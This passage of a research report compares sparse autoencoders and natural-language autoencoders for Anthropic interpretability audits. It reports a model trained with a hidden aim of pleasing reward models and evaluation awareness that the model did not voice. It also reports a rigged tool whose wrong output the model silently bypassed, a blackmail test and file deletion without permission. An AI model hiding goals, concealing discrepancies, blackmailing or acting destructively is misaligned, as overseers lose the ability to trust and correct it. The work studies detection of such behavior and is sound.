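About 95% of the training text resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. These autoencoders therefore had nearly the same kind of data as a pretraining dictionary, so comparing the two is informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them on a version of the Anthropic model that had a hidden aim of pleasing reward models and was trained partly on invented documents about errors in reward models. In earlier work, AI investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included these documents, but failed with one trained on data without them.

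For the new test, the researchers left the documents out of the training data for both tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help investigators. Investigators using the natural-language autoencoder could identify the underlying aim even without access to the model's training data. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits they found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

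The SAE results fit the frequency argument well. The fine-tuned model had learned a concept, and a dictionary trained on text that never mentioned it didn't isolate it. But the comparison doesn't show that training text is the only reason dictionaries fail, or that words are generally better than latents. The word-based autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights, unlike the SAE's, already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents.

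This also raises the possibility that the autoencoder's answer came from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. That is less likely because explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not reward models. If the explanations came only from inherited knowledge, the layer should have mattered less.

### What the explanations add and what they cost

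Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to a test. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The share was 4% (2 of 50) on real programming sessions, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. The rate fell when the researchers subtracted a direction for testing from the activations, which is some evidence that the explanations reflect something real in the activations.

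However, the explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, for example, they may include a king or a source that the text doesn't mention. The researchers recommend trusting broad themes that recur over several tokens and checking them with another method.

In one such check, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The written explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. In an analysis based on SAE latents, a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which supported this hypothesis about why the model reported 491.

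SAEs are more practical than token-by-token explanations for long transcripts. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 50,000-token game of Diplomacy would require about 25 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Explaining only a sample of tokens takes less computation but can miss short passages. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, explanations of 50 sampled tokens revealed awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

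### How Anthropic's practice has changed

Anthropic now uses SAEs alongside several other tools. It studied evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 with SAE latents. For Mythos Preview, it measured evaluation awareness with written explanations and with directions computed from contrasting prompts, but still used SAE latents to monitor RL transcripts and study overeager actions. In tests of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers steered the model with SAE latents and with directions for emotions and personality traits. The groups that reliably changed the model's behavior were the emotion and trait directions, which came from contrasting examples rather than the SAE.

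Anthropic notes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the outputs of tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". This is a reason to want explanations in words even when a dictionary contains the right latents. Anthropic is still developing SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which may suit behavior that extends over a whole message.

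These changes are weak evidence about pretraining dictionaries because readability and convenience could explain them. To test the question directly, researchers could train two SAEs of the same size on the same layer of one agent, one using web text and the other using the agent's own transcripts, and compare how well each isolates behaviors such as searching for credentials or hiding a leaked answer.
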